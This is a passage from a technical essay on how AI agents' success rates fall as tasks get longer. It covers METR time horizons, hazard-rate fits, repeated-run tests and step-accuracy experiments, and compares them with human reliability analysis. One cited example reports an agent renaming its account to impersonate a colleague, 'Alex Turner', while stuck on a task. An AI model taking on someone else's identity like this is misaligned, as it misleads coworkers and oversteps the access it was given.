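They do agree that the hazard is not constant. A log-logistic curve with β = 1 has a hazard of 1/(h + t), which halves between the start of the task and the 50% horizon. METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore already had a declining hazard when Ord proposed a constant one.

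Progress between models came almost entirely from a lower overall hazard. Hamilton found no correlation between a model's size and κ. When he added METR's January 2026 data, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same overall hazard as people but still had a higher κ. He cautions that the two parameters are correlated and that the data are limited, especially for early models that failed almost every task.

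These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote in February 2026 that AI agents probably do not have a constant hazard. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He did not rely on the better fit, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

Ord was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A lower κ, closer to the human value, would have explained this perfectly, but Hamilton's estimate put its κ close to that of other agents. Ord suspects noise in the data for individual models.

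Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve to METR's log-logistic curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. But he warns that its estimate of the 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the log-logistic estimate, and that the data cannot show which is right. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

Ord's title describes the hazard as declining during a task. But the fits compare tasks of different lengths, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same decline.

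### The same formula on a crew's curve

The Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model also uses a Weibull curve. The curve's shape parameter for unfamiliar faults, 0.8, falls within Hamilton's range for AI models. The resemblance is only mathematical, because the curves measure different things.

The HCR model uses the time the crew has divided by the median time the task requires. Hamilton's fit instead multiplies the time the task takes a person by the agent's hazard rate. A longer task therefore lowers the variable in the HCR model and raises it in Hamilton's fit.

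In the HCR model, the crew has a 26% chance of not responding when it has 20 minutes for a 12-minute diagnosis of an unfamiliar fault, and a 6% chance when it has 40 minutes. For an agent with κ = 0.8, doubling the time a task takes a human from one horizon to two raises the probability of failure from 50% to 70%.

A shape parameter below 1 also has opposite implications, because it means a falling rate of correct responses for the crew but a falling rate of failures for the agent.

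### Why human time mixes length with difficulty

A task can take a person two hours because it has many easy steps or because it has one hard problem. If a two-hour task has 40 routine steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the agent completes the whole task 67% of the time. Suppose the agent also succeeds in 67% of runs on a two-hour task that depends on finding one obscure fault. Both tasks contribute the same success rate at two hours, but an analyst can predict success on a longer task only from the first. With 80 routine steps, the success rate would be 45%. A fault that takes a person four hours to find might be nearly as easy for the agent as the two-hour fault, or impossible.

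METR's definition of a task strengthens the link between length and difficulty that Hamilton notes in METR's data. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. This definition makes sense for measuring ability, but it excludes tasks that could get longer without getting harder.

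*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. It uses results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and fits a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of time. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, but it rose almost steadily elsewhere. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

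If two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI, an agent's success rates on them should be close together. That is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard per human minute, under which an agent with a one-hour half-life should complete 98% of two-minute tasks and 71% of 30-minute tasks.

The relationship between human time and difficulty for models varies even more across kinds of work. Using the same method, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs.

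Work inside companies shows a similar gap. Faisal cites calculations that the author Ramez Naam made from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

The human time also depends on what the person already knows. METR's contractors start with little or no background on the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An engineer who has worked at a plant for years might take 30 minutes to diagnose a fault that would take a newcomer two hours. An analyst who looked up the engineer's 30 minutes on METR's curve would get too high a success rate, because the curve is based on newcomers' times.

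## Repeated runs of one task as a test of the failure rate within it

Hamilton and Ord took METR's results as evidence that an agent's hazard rate falls as it works through a task, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same results.

### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Suppose an agent's hazard is always 6% per minute of human time on hard tasks and always 1% on easy tasks. At every task length, 80% of the tasks are hard. The last column of the table gives the hazard calculated from the overall success rate, without separating the two kinds of task.

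| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Overall success | Hard tasks' share of successes | Overall hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 5.0% |
| 25 minutes | 22% | 78% | 33% | 53% | 3.7% |
| 50 minutes | 5% | 61% | 16% | 25% | 2.2% |
| 75 minutes | 1% | 47% | 10% | 9% | 1.4% |

The overall hazard falls by more than two-thirds, although it does not fall within either kind of task. At longer lengths the successes come mostly from easy tasks, so the overall hazard approaches 1%.

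The hazards and the 80% share come from *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985), which covers populations whose members differ in their risk of dying or dropping out. In one example, released prisoners reoffend less often as time passes. Each person's risk could still be constant if some have reformed and others have not. Pooling can even hide a rising hazard. In another example, 5% of the population never failed and the hazard for everyone else rose steadily, but the overall hazard rose at first and then fell.

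Ord mentioned the possibility of such a mixture of tasks in a footnote to his original half-life essay.

### What one run per task leaves open

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how much the pooled curve leaves undecided. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty Z, which multiplies a hazard that all tasks share. The chance of success on a task with human time t is

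P(success) = exp(−Z × (t/s)^κ_w).

Here s sets the time scale, and κ_w is the Weibull shape within a task. Z can have any distribution across tasks, as long as the distribution is the same for short tasks as for long ones.

Zhao proved that this model can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if κ_w is at least β. Differences between tasks make the hazard seem to fall faster than it does within them, so the slope sets a lower limit on κ_w but no upper limit. If β is below 1, the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. If β is 1, it could be constant or rising, and if β is above 1, it must be rising.

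β is 1 or less when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an analyst can check which case applies from the ratio of the two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that ratio is almost exactly a quarter.

The same limit applies to Weibull fits. Hamilton's κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models shows only that κ_w is at least that large. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, a Weibull curve fitted to the results had a κ of 0.53, below Hamilton's range.

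### Comparing two runs with one

Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. Suppose an agent attempts a one-hour task twice. If its hazard is constant, the chance that both runs succeed equals its chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same difficulty, because either way it faces two hours of the same hazard. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of the long task is riskier than the first, so two successes at one hour are more likely than one success at two hours. If the hazard falls, the two successes are less likely than the one.

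The algebra takes two steps. On any one task, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of the single-run chance, or exp(−2Z(t/s)^κ_w). The 2 can then move inside the bracket, because

2 × (t/s)^κ_w = (2^(1/κ_w) × t/s)^κ_w.

Succeeding twice on a task of length t is therefore as likely as succeeding once on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/κ_w) times as long. This holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over all tasks:

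pass^2 at length t = single-run success at length 2^(1/κ_w) × t.

With task length on a log scale, the pass^2 curve is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/κ_w doublings. A shift of one doubling indicates a constant hazard, a larger shift a falling hazard, and a smaller shift a rising hazard.

The next table applies this to an agent with a two-hour horizon and Zhao's illustrative slope of 0.8. Every row has the same single-run curve.

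| Hazard within tasks | κ_w | Shift in doublings | Both runs succeed on a two-hour task | Length at which both succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 1.25 | 33% | 50 minutes |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 36% | 60 minutes |
| Rising | 2 | 0.5 | 43% | 85 minutes |
| Every task always or never solved | infinite | 0 | 50% | 120 minutes |

The differences in the fourth column are small, so an estimate of κ_w requires many tasks. Zhao makes it in three steps.

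1. Calculate the share of successful runs for each task, and fit a log-logistic curve to these shares.
2. Calculate the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. If four of six runs succeeded, both runs succeeded in six of the 15 possible pairs, or 40%. (Squaring 4/6 gives 44%, which is too high because it also pairs each run with itself.)
3. Fit a second curve with the same slope to the shares from step 2. Its distance to the left of the first curve, in doublings, is the estimate of 1/κ_w.

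### How often repeated runs agree

The shift is short when an agent's runs on the same task usually have the same result, as GPT-5's did. It always solved about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. If each run had had a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon, all six runs would have had the same result on only 3% of them.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's whole data set. They grouped runs by model and task, and in 83% of the groups the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If runs were independent and success depended only on how long the task takes humans, the share would still be high, at about 60%, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. To account for the difference, their main statistical model gives each task its own difficulty and allows one agent's runs on the same task to be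 correlated.

Older results from another benchmark are similar. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single runs and solved 25% of tasks in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, it would have solved only 2% of tasks all eight times. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends using the gap between the observed and expected rates, here 23 percentage points, as a quick test for hidden correlation between runs.

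METR's rough thirds give a first estimate of GPT-5's shift. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the remaining third, a single run succeeds on 50% of tasks, and two runs both succeed on 33% + 8%, or about 42%. With the slope of 1.11 that Zhao fitted for GPT-5, the shift is 0.44 doublings. Zhao's estimate, from all pairs of runs on tasks of every length, is 0.27. Both are well below the one doubling that a constant hazard would produce.

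### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao used METR's published run-by-run data for its original suite of 170 tasks and its enlarged suite of 228. The two sets of results are not independent, because they share 155 tasks and some runs. Zhao analysed 33 models on the original suite and 20 on the enlarged one, and calculated 95% intervals by resampling groups of related tasks. "Frontier models" here are those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. There are five on the original suite and ten on the enlarged one.

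None of the main analyses produced an interval for 1/κ_w entirely above one, so there is no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. Zhao points out that this does not rule out a falling hazard.

For many frontier models, the whole interval was below one, which suggests a rising hazard. The table gives estimates from pairs of runs that METR started in different batches. A dash means the model was not in the frontier group for that suite or had too few such pairs.

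| Model | 1/κ_w on the original suite | 1/κ_w on the enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20–0.76) | — |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17–0.76) | 0.46 (0.21–0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12–0.54) | 0.45 (0.23–0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16–0.79) | — |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03–0.61) | — |
| Claude Opus 4 | — | 0.67 (0.37–1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | — | 0.52 (0.27–0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | — | 0.57 (0.28–1.05) |

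All five intervals for the original suite and three of the five for the enlarged suite are below one. Zhao did not adjust the intervals for the number of models tested. For o3 and GPT-5 on the original suite, the slopes of the single-run curve, 1.07 and 1.11, already indicated the same direction.

Zhao cites a similar result from Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the same data. The human task time at which four runs all succeed half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the observed ratio corresponds to a 1/κ_w of about 0.6.

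Taken literally, the estimates imply that reliability drops steeply as tasks get longer. Suppose GPT-5 has a 90% chance of success on a task. With a constant hazard, it would succeed on a version twice as long 81% of the time. With its estimate of 0.30 from the original suite, it would succeed only 36% of the time, and with the 0.45 from the enlarged suite, 61%. An analyst could not rely on either figure, because they differ so much for the same model.

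The results also depend on which tasks Zhao included. The next table counts the frontier models whose whole interval was below one.

| Runs included | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, tasks of at least 8 minutes | 4 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| All pairs, tasks of at most 4 hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
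| All pairs, human-timed tasks | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| All pairs, tasks with estimated times | — | 0 of 6 |

The evidence from the enlarged suite disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people completed under timed conditions. This may partly be because fewer tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates also changed. The median 1/κ_w across all the models was 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with only human-timed tasks and 0.98 with only tasks whose times were estimated.

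Both subsets therefore gave a longer shift than the full suite, although fewer models had enough data for the estimated tasks. Mixing the two kinds of task could explain this. According to METR, most of its longer tasks have no human timings, so the proportion of estimated tasks is higher at the long end of the curve. If agents perform differently on the two kinds, this change in the mix can lengthen or shorten the shift. Zhao considers this a possible cause, along with errors in the human times, but could not confirm either.

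### Errors in human times

The human times are imprecise. METR calculated that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of its staff's estimates are within a factor of four. If two tasks are both listed at two hours, one might take one hour and the other four, which would add to the apparent differences between tasks of the same listed length.

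Random timing errors make the recorded times more spread out than the true ones. This stretches every horizontal distance on the graph, including the shift, and makes a rising hazard harder to detect. Correcting for it lowered the frontier models' median 1/κ_w from 0.39 to 0.34 on the original suite and from 0.52 to 0.43 on the enlarged one. However, if METR's figures are sound averages and the true task lengths vary around them, the errors do not stretch the shift and the correction is too large.

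Estimated times also affect how much tasks of equal length seem to differ in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) gives each task its own difficulty. It puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but at less than one minute on tasks picked at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that errors in the estimated times had probably inflated the spread in difficulty. In the statistician's own model, which used only human-timed tasks to calculate horizons, recent AI models' 80% horizons were about twice METR's published figures.

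### Runs that are not independent

Runs can also agree because of a shared cause unrelated to the task's difficulty. For example, a server fault could make every run in a batch fail, or a model with almost no randomness in its output could repeat the same steps each time. Either would shorten the shift and make a constant hazard look like a rising one.

Exact repetition seems unlikely to be the main explanation. In reliability tests by researchers at Princeton, agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but the order of the actions and the number of tokens used varied.

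Zhao used pairs from different batches to remove the effect of faults within a batch. Pairs from the same batch did not agree noticeably more often than pairs from different batches, but this comparison could easily miss a weak correlation, since in simulations it detected a true correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. On the enlarged suite, the correlation within a batch would have to be at least 0.26 to raise a frontier model's estimate to 1, and the data rule out a correlation that large. On the original suite, the data cannot rule out a large enough correlation, so the result there depends on the pairs from different batches. Using these pairs does not remove the effect of a fault that affects every batch.

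### A long task as a short one continued

The most important assumption in Zhao's method is that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. This assumption is necessary because METR's data never include the same task at two lengths. Without it, κ_w cannot describe how the hazard changes during a task, and a value above 1 would mean only that a task's difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs to complete it.

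This assumption may not hold for METR's typical long task, in which each repair reveals a new problem and the later problems may be harder than the first. METR also says it mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within a year or two. If this makes its long tasks unusually hard for their length, a constant hazard would appear to rise.

Zhao also assumes that the single-run curve across tasks is log-logistic, and the result depends on that curve being right. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curves predict METR's data better than a log-logistic does, but much of the improvement comes from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, so it may matter less for the frontier models. The result does not depend on a Weibull hazard within tasks, because any hazard whose average never rises would give a shift of at least one doubling.

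The right precaution depends on which of the two readings of a high κ_w is correct. If an agent becomes more likely to fail as it works, for example because its mistakes accumulate, an operator might reduce failures by checking the work halfway and handing it to a fresh run. If longer tasks are harder than expected from their human times, a fresh run would face the same difficulty. To find out which reading is correct, researchers have to lengthen a single task and run each version many times.

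## Experiments that vary the number of steps

An experimenter can lengthen a task by adding steps while holding everything else fixed, which isn't possible with METR's data. The per-step rate model gives the simplest prediction for such an experiment: a run of N steps succeeds with probability p^N, where p is the probability of success at each step.

### The arithmetic of a constant rate

Setting p^N equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for N gives

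N = ln(s) / ln(p).

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, ln(0.5)/ln(0.99) is 68.97, so success falls below one half at 69 steps.

| Success per step | Longest run with at least 50% success | Longest run with at least 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 steps | none |
| 99% | 68 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

As in Ord's half-life model, halving a small failure rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a gain in step accuracy that looks small on a short test can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

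A more general formula lets the chance of failure change from step to step:

P(no failure in N steps) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N).

Here λ_t is the hazard at step t. This formula always holds, and the per-step rate model is the case where every λ_t is equal.

### When every step has to be right

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that doesn't require the model to plan or to remember anything from training. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. A run counts as a success only if it contains no mistakes.

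The experiment covered seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest almost always got the first step right, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, its success rate would still have been 86% at turn 15. To fall to 50% by then, its accuracy per step must have averaged about 95.5% or less.

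The first step is a poor guide to later ones partly because it adds a number to zero, so the model only has to look the number up. Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models stayed almost perfect when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. They slowly got worse at keeping a running total of numbers they were given directly, and got much worse when they had to combine all the parts. Multiplying the success rates of the separate parts would therefore have overestimated success on the whole step.

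*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same Qwen3 models on an easier task, in which the model writes down a counter, reads it back and raises it by one at each step. The models kept the counter correctly where they had failed to keep the running total. Inserting blocks of text impaired their tracking of the counter far more than their handling of the current item.

Even the size of a step is partly arbitrary. When Sinha and colleagues kept the number of additions fixed but put more words into each turn, success changed in no consistent direction. Qwen3-32B did poorly with many small turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with either very small or very large ones. A value of p measured for one way of dividing the work may not apply to another.

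Reasoning let models complete far longer runs. In a version that gave the model all the words in a single turn and checked only the final total, GPT-5 summed 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the per-step rate model, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 9,750 steps.

### Errors in the model's own history

In the turn-by-turn version, step accuracy fell as runs went on. The growing length of the history could cause this, as could the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

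Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy. The drop was smaller for larger models, and the largest were almost perfectly accurate. But each increase in the share of errors in the history lowered accuracy further, even for the largest models that answered without reasoning. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow a history full of errors with more errors.

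Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning may not give the same protection on harder tasks. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in the context, and performance dropped by 10–20%. Some of the drop remained even when the models were told about the errors or correctly checked the attempts themselves.

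However, self-conditioning cannot explain why success fell so quickly in the running-total task. A run in that task fails at its first mistake, when its history contains no earlier mistakes to influence it. Self-conditioning can affect success only in tasks where an agent can recover from an error.

Average step accuracy can therefore understate the chance of an error-free run. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right until its first error and 80% afterwards. After 69 steps, half of its runs are still free of errors, but average accuracy has dropped to about 90% because the other half are now at 80%. Multiplying the 69 step averages together would give a 1% chance of an error-free run instead of 50%.

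The same problem affects a result in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), which tested nine mostly older models on synthetic tasks of different lengths. In long runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard. But Mittal also reports that agents rarely recovered after their first error, so the average would fall even with a constant hazard, because more runs would already have gone wrong by the later steps.

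The two studies got different results when they shortened the history. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by showing the model only its most recent turns, which works because the latest total contains everything the model needs. In Mittal's tasks, each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by 0.64 with the full history and by 0.50 with a shortened one. Mittal suggests that shortening the history removed earlier work the models relied on.

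### When only the end result counts

Real tasks often let an agent correct a mistake or skip a step. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated online services, which they operate by sending requests. In a single segment, an agent might have to renew an expired access token and then fetch a reading. The study also chained up to 20 segments together, and 19 models attempted every task five times.

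GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single segments. From this, the per-step rate model predicts a pass rate of 0.949^20, or 35%, for chains of 20 segments. GPT-5.5 passed 72.7% of them, which is about the rate the per-step model predicts for chains of six.

No model ever passed the full chain in two of the eleven services, perhaps because the instructions omit steps that the grading software checks. Excluding those two services raises GPT-5.5's pass rate from 72.7% to 88.9%. Across all 19 models, the pass rate on the other nine services was 74.4%, compared with the 41.4% predicted from each model's results on single segments of each service.

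Part of the gap comes from the grading. To pass a chain, an agent needs only the right final answer, the right final state and the earlier results that later ones depend on. Few segments depend on each other, so an agent can skip some and still pass. The median successful run made 14 requests for 20 segments. Many agents therefore carried out fewer than 20 steps, so 20 is the wrong value of N.

The failures were also concentrated in two of the nine services. In 77% of failed runs, the agent brought the service to the correct state and then returned a wrong or incomplete answer, and almost all of these failures occurred in those two services. The published counts imply that in the other seven, the models passed about 92.5% of the 20-segment chains, almost the same as their 92.9% on single segments. Most of the decline came from a particular difficulty in two chains. Excluding the two worst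 services after seeing the results biases the pass rate upward, but a hazard spread evenly over the steps could hardly produce such a pattern.

### Curves that look geometric and curves that fall faster

Mittal compared three possible shapes for the decline in success: geometric (p^N), a straight line, and a threshold beyond which success collapses. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of nine models and four kinds of task. This is evidence against the other two shapes, but much weaker evidence for a constant hazard, because Mittal did not test curves whose hazard gradually rises or falls, such as a Weibull.

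In three of the four kinds of task, the model receives a list of operations, such as changes to account balances or edits to a short string. In the fourth, it uses a tool to follow a hidden chain of links for a set number of steps. The last column below shows the success rate expected at 16 steps if the chance of success at each step is constant, which is the square of the success rate at eight steps.

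| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

The first three models' success rates fell faster than the per-step rate model predicts. GPT-4o-mini's rate collapsed earlier, between four and eight steps. All the published rates are close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 runs per cell, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 87% to 13%. One possible cause is that the agent must count its steps and stop at the right link, which may become harder on longer chains. Replies that the software could not read as a valid action also became more common in longer runs.

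An analyst should not use Mittal's projections for real work. The paper gives an average success rate of 61% per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, but a constant 61% rate would give only about 2% (0.61^8). Averaging separate curves for strong and weak models could produce the 42% figure.

*Beyond pass@1* also reports that success rates fall faster than geometrically as tasks get longer. Ten open models attempted 396 tasks, grouped by human time into short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to two hours) and anything longer. The paper treats medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long, so it predicts the short-task success rate squared for medium tasks and raised to the fourth power for long ones. It supports its claim with two comparisons, Qwen3 30B on long tasks and Mistral Nemo on medium ones. The next table applies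 the same rule more widely.

| Model | Short | Medium, predicted | Medium, observed | Long, predicted | Long, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 86.3% | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Average of all ten | 75.9% | 62.1% | 59.8% | 45.6% | 50.5% |

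On long tasks, eight of the ten models did better than the prediction, including Mistral Nemo. The average success rate was 52.1% on the longest tasks, slightly higher than on the long ones. If the tasks differed only in length, a constant failure rate would make the success rate lower on the longest tasks.

Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length needed 15 to 25. From the shortest group of tasks to the longest, the average share of a task completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for documents. The two kinds of task also differ in many other ways, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of adding steps to a task.

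### Whether correlated errors can speed up the decline

Wan and colleagues suggest that chains succeed more often than predicted partly because steps within a run tend to succeed or fail together. *Beyond pass@1* uses the same kind of correlation to explain why success would fall faster than predicted. If every step has to be right and each step's accuracy stays fixed, this correlation can explain only why chains succeed more often than predicted.

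For two steps that each succeed with probability p, the exact result is

P(both succeed) = p² + c,

where c is the covariance, which is positive when the steps tend to have the same outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an extreme case in which one toss of a fair coin decides both steps. Each succeeds half the time, and both succeed half the time, although multiplying the two rates gives a quarter. If the steps always have opposite outcomes, they never both succeed.

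The hazard formula extends the argument to longer runs. If an agent that has made no errors so far is at least as likely as average to get the next step right, every factor in the formula is at least p, so the product is at least p^N.

When errors are positively correlated but their average number stays the same, they are concentrated in fewer runs, so more runs have no errors. *Beyond pass@1* correctly observes that positive correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run, but it wrongly concludes that fewer runs will have no errors. Suppose each of 100 steps fails 1% of the time. If the steps are independent, 37% of runs have no errors. If half the runs never fail a step and the other half fail each step 2% of the time, the average is still 1%, but 57% of runs have no errors.

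The claim can hold for a task that tolerates a few mistakes. If a run in the same example can still succeed with one error, independent steps give 74% success and the mixture gives 70%, because the mixture's errors tend to occur several to a run. But *Beyond pass@1* derives its result for runs in which all steps succeed, so this case does not make its argument correct.

A faster decline under strict scoring must have another cause, such as harder later steps or accuracy that falls as the history grows. The observed tendency of confused agents to stay confused cannot explain it, because that tendency affects only runs that already contain an error. Crews may also be more likely to fail a step after failing the previous one, so HRA has rules for dependence between errors.

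### Sound, contaminated and failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. For most of that time, it could still have recovered from the error by looking up the right person.

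Their three-state model allows for this condition. At each step:

- a sound run becomes contaminated with probability q;
- a contaminated run becomes sound again with probability r, fails for good with probability b, or stays contaminated;
- a failed run stays failed.

Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate the model with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, values they chose for the example rather than estimated from data. The table shows results for their two recovery rates, 0 and 0.25, and for one in between. The hazard is the chance of failing permanently at a given step.

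| Recovery per step, r | Not failed after 100 steps | Sound after 100 steps | Hazard at step 10 | Hazard at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 5% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 23% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 58% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The chance that a run never contains an error is 0.97^100, or 4.8%, in every row. Requiring every step to be right would therefore give a success rate of about 5% whatever the recovery rate, while checking only the final state would give 5%, 23% or 58%. Sinha and colleagues required every step to be right, and Wan and colleagues mostly checked only the final state. This difference in scoring alone could put one study's results below p^N and the other's well above it.

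The hazard also rises along the run, even though q, r and b stay constant, because a sound run must become contaminated before it can fail. The rising hazard that Zhao inferred from METR's data therefore need not mean that later steps are harder.

When recovery is fast, the hazard soon settles near q × b/(r + b), where q is the chance of a new error and b/(r + b) is the share of errors that end in failure. With r = 0.25, this is 0.03 × 0.05/0.30, or 0.5% per step. An HRA analyst who credits recovery makes a similar calculation, multiplying the probability of an error by the probability that the crew does not correct it in time.

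To see where errors enter real runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the runs where they could measure it, which were most of them, the fault that led to the failure typically entered 18% of the way through, and its effect on the outcome became visible much later. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. No response completely removed the error, usually because the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

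According to the annotations, returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the agent would have failed again even after such a return, because the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping was wrong. No people checked the annotations systematically, but in 59% of the runs that already had a human label for the origin of the fault, the annotated origin was within one step of it.

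These figures cannot be used to estimate r, because the study included only failed runs and an estimate requires successful runs as well. In the last row of the table, agents repair five out of six errors, but every failed run still ends with one they did not repair. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a measurement that includes both kinds of run, from an older coding agent based on GPT-4. Its attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time. After one failed edit, the chance of eventual success fell to 57.2%, so the agent still recovered more than half the time.

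### Checking each step before the next

A system can also catch errors before they enter the run. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The system sampled several answers for each move and accepted one by vote.

Suppose each answer is wrong 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves is practically zero. If the system accepts the first answer to receive three votes, it makes a wrong move at most about once in 100 million moves, and the whole run succeeds about 99% of the time.

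Independent errors matter much more here than in the earlier examples, because if the model keeps repeating a mistake, more votes only confirm it. A few moves needed many more votes than the rest, which the paper attributes to correlated errors. The system reduced these errors by discarding suspicious answers. The puzzle also divides into moves of the same kind that each follow a known rule. An agent diagnosing a plant fault has no such list of steps, and the steps it needs may depend on what it finds.

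## Quantifying a task whole or step by step

An analyst who has a full list of a task's steps may still choose to quantify the task as a whole. In HRA, a human failure event represents a human failure in a plant's risk model. THERP divides the event into steps, gives each step an error probability and combines the probabilities. SPAR-H and the time-reliability curves give the whole event a single probability.

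Suppose a crew must carry out 20 steps to start a backup cooling system, and an error in any of them makes the start fail. If each step has an error probability of 0.01 and the errors are independent, the crew's probability of failure is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. An analyst who assigns 0.01 to the whole job estimates that probability at only 1%.

### THERP's event tree

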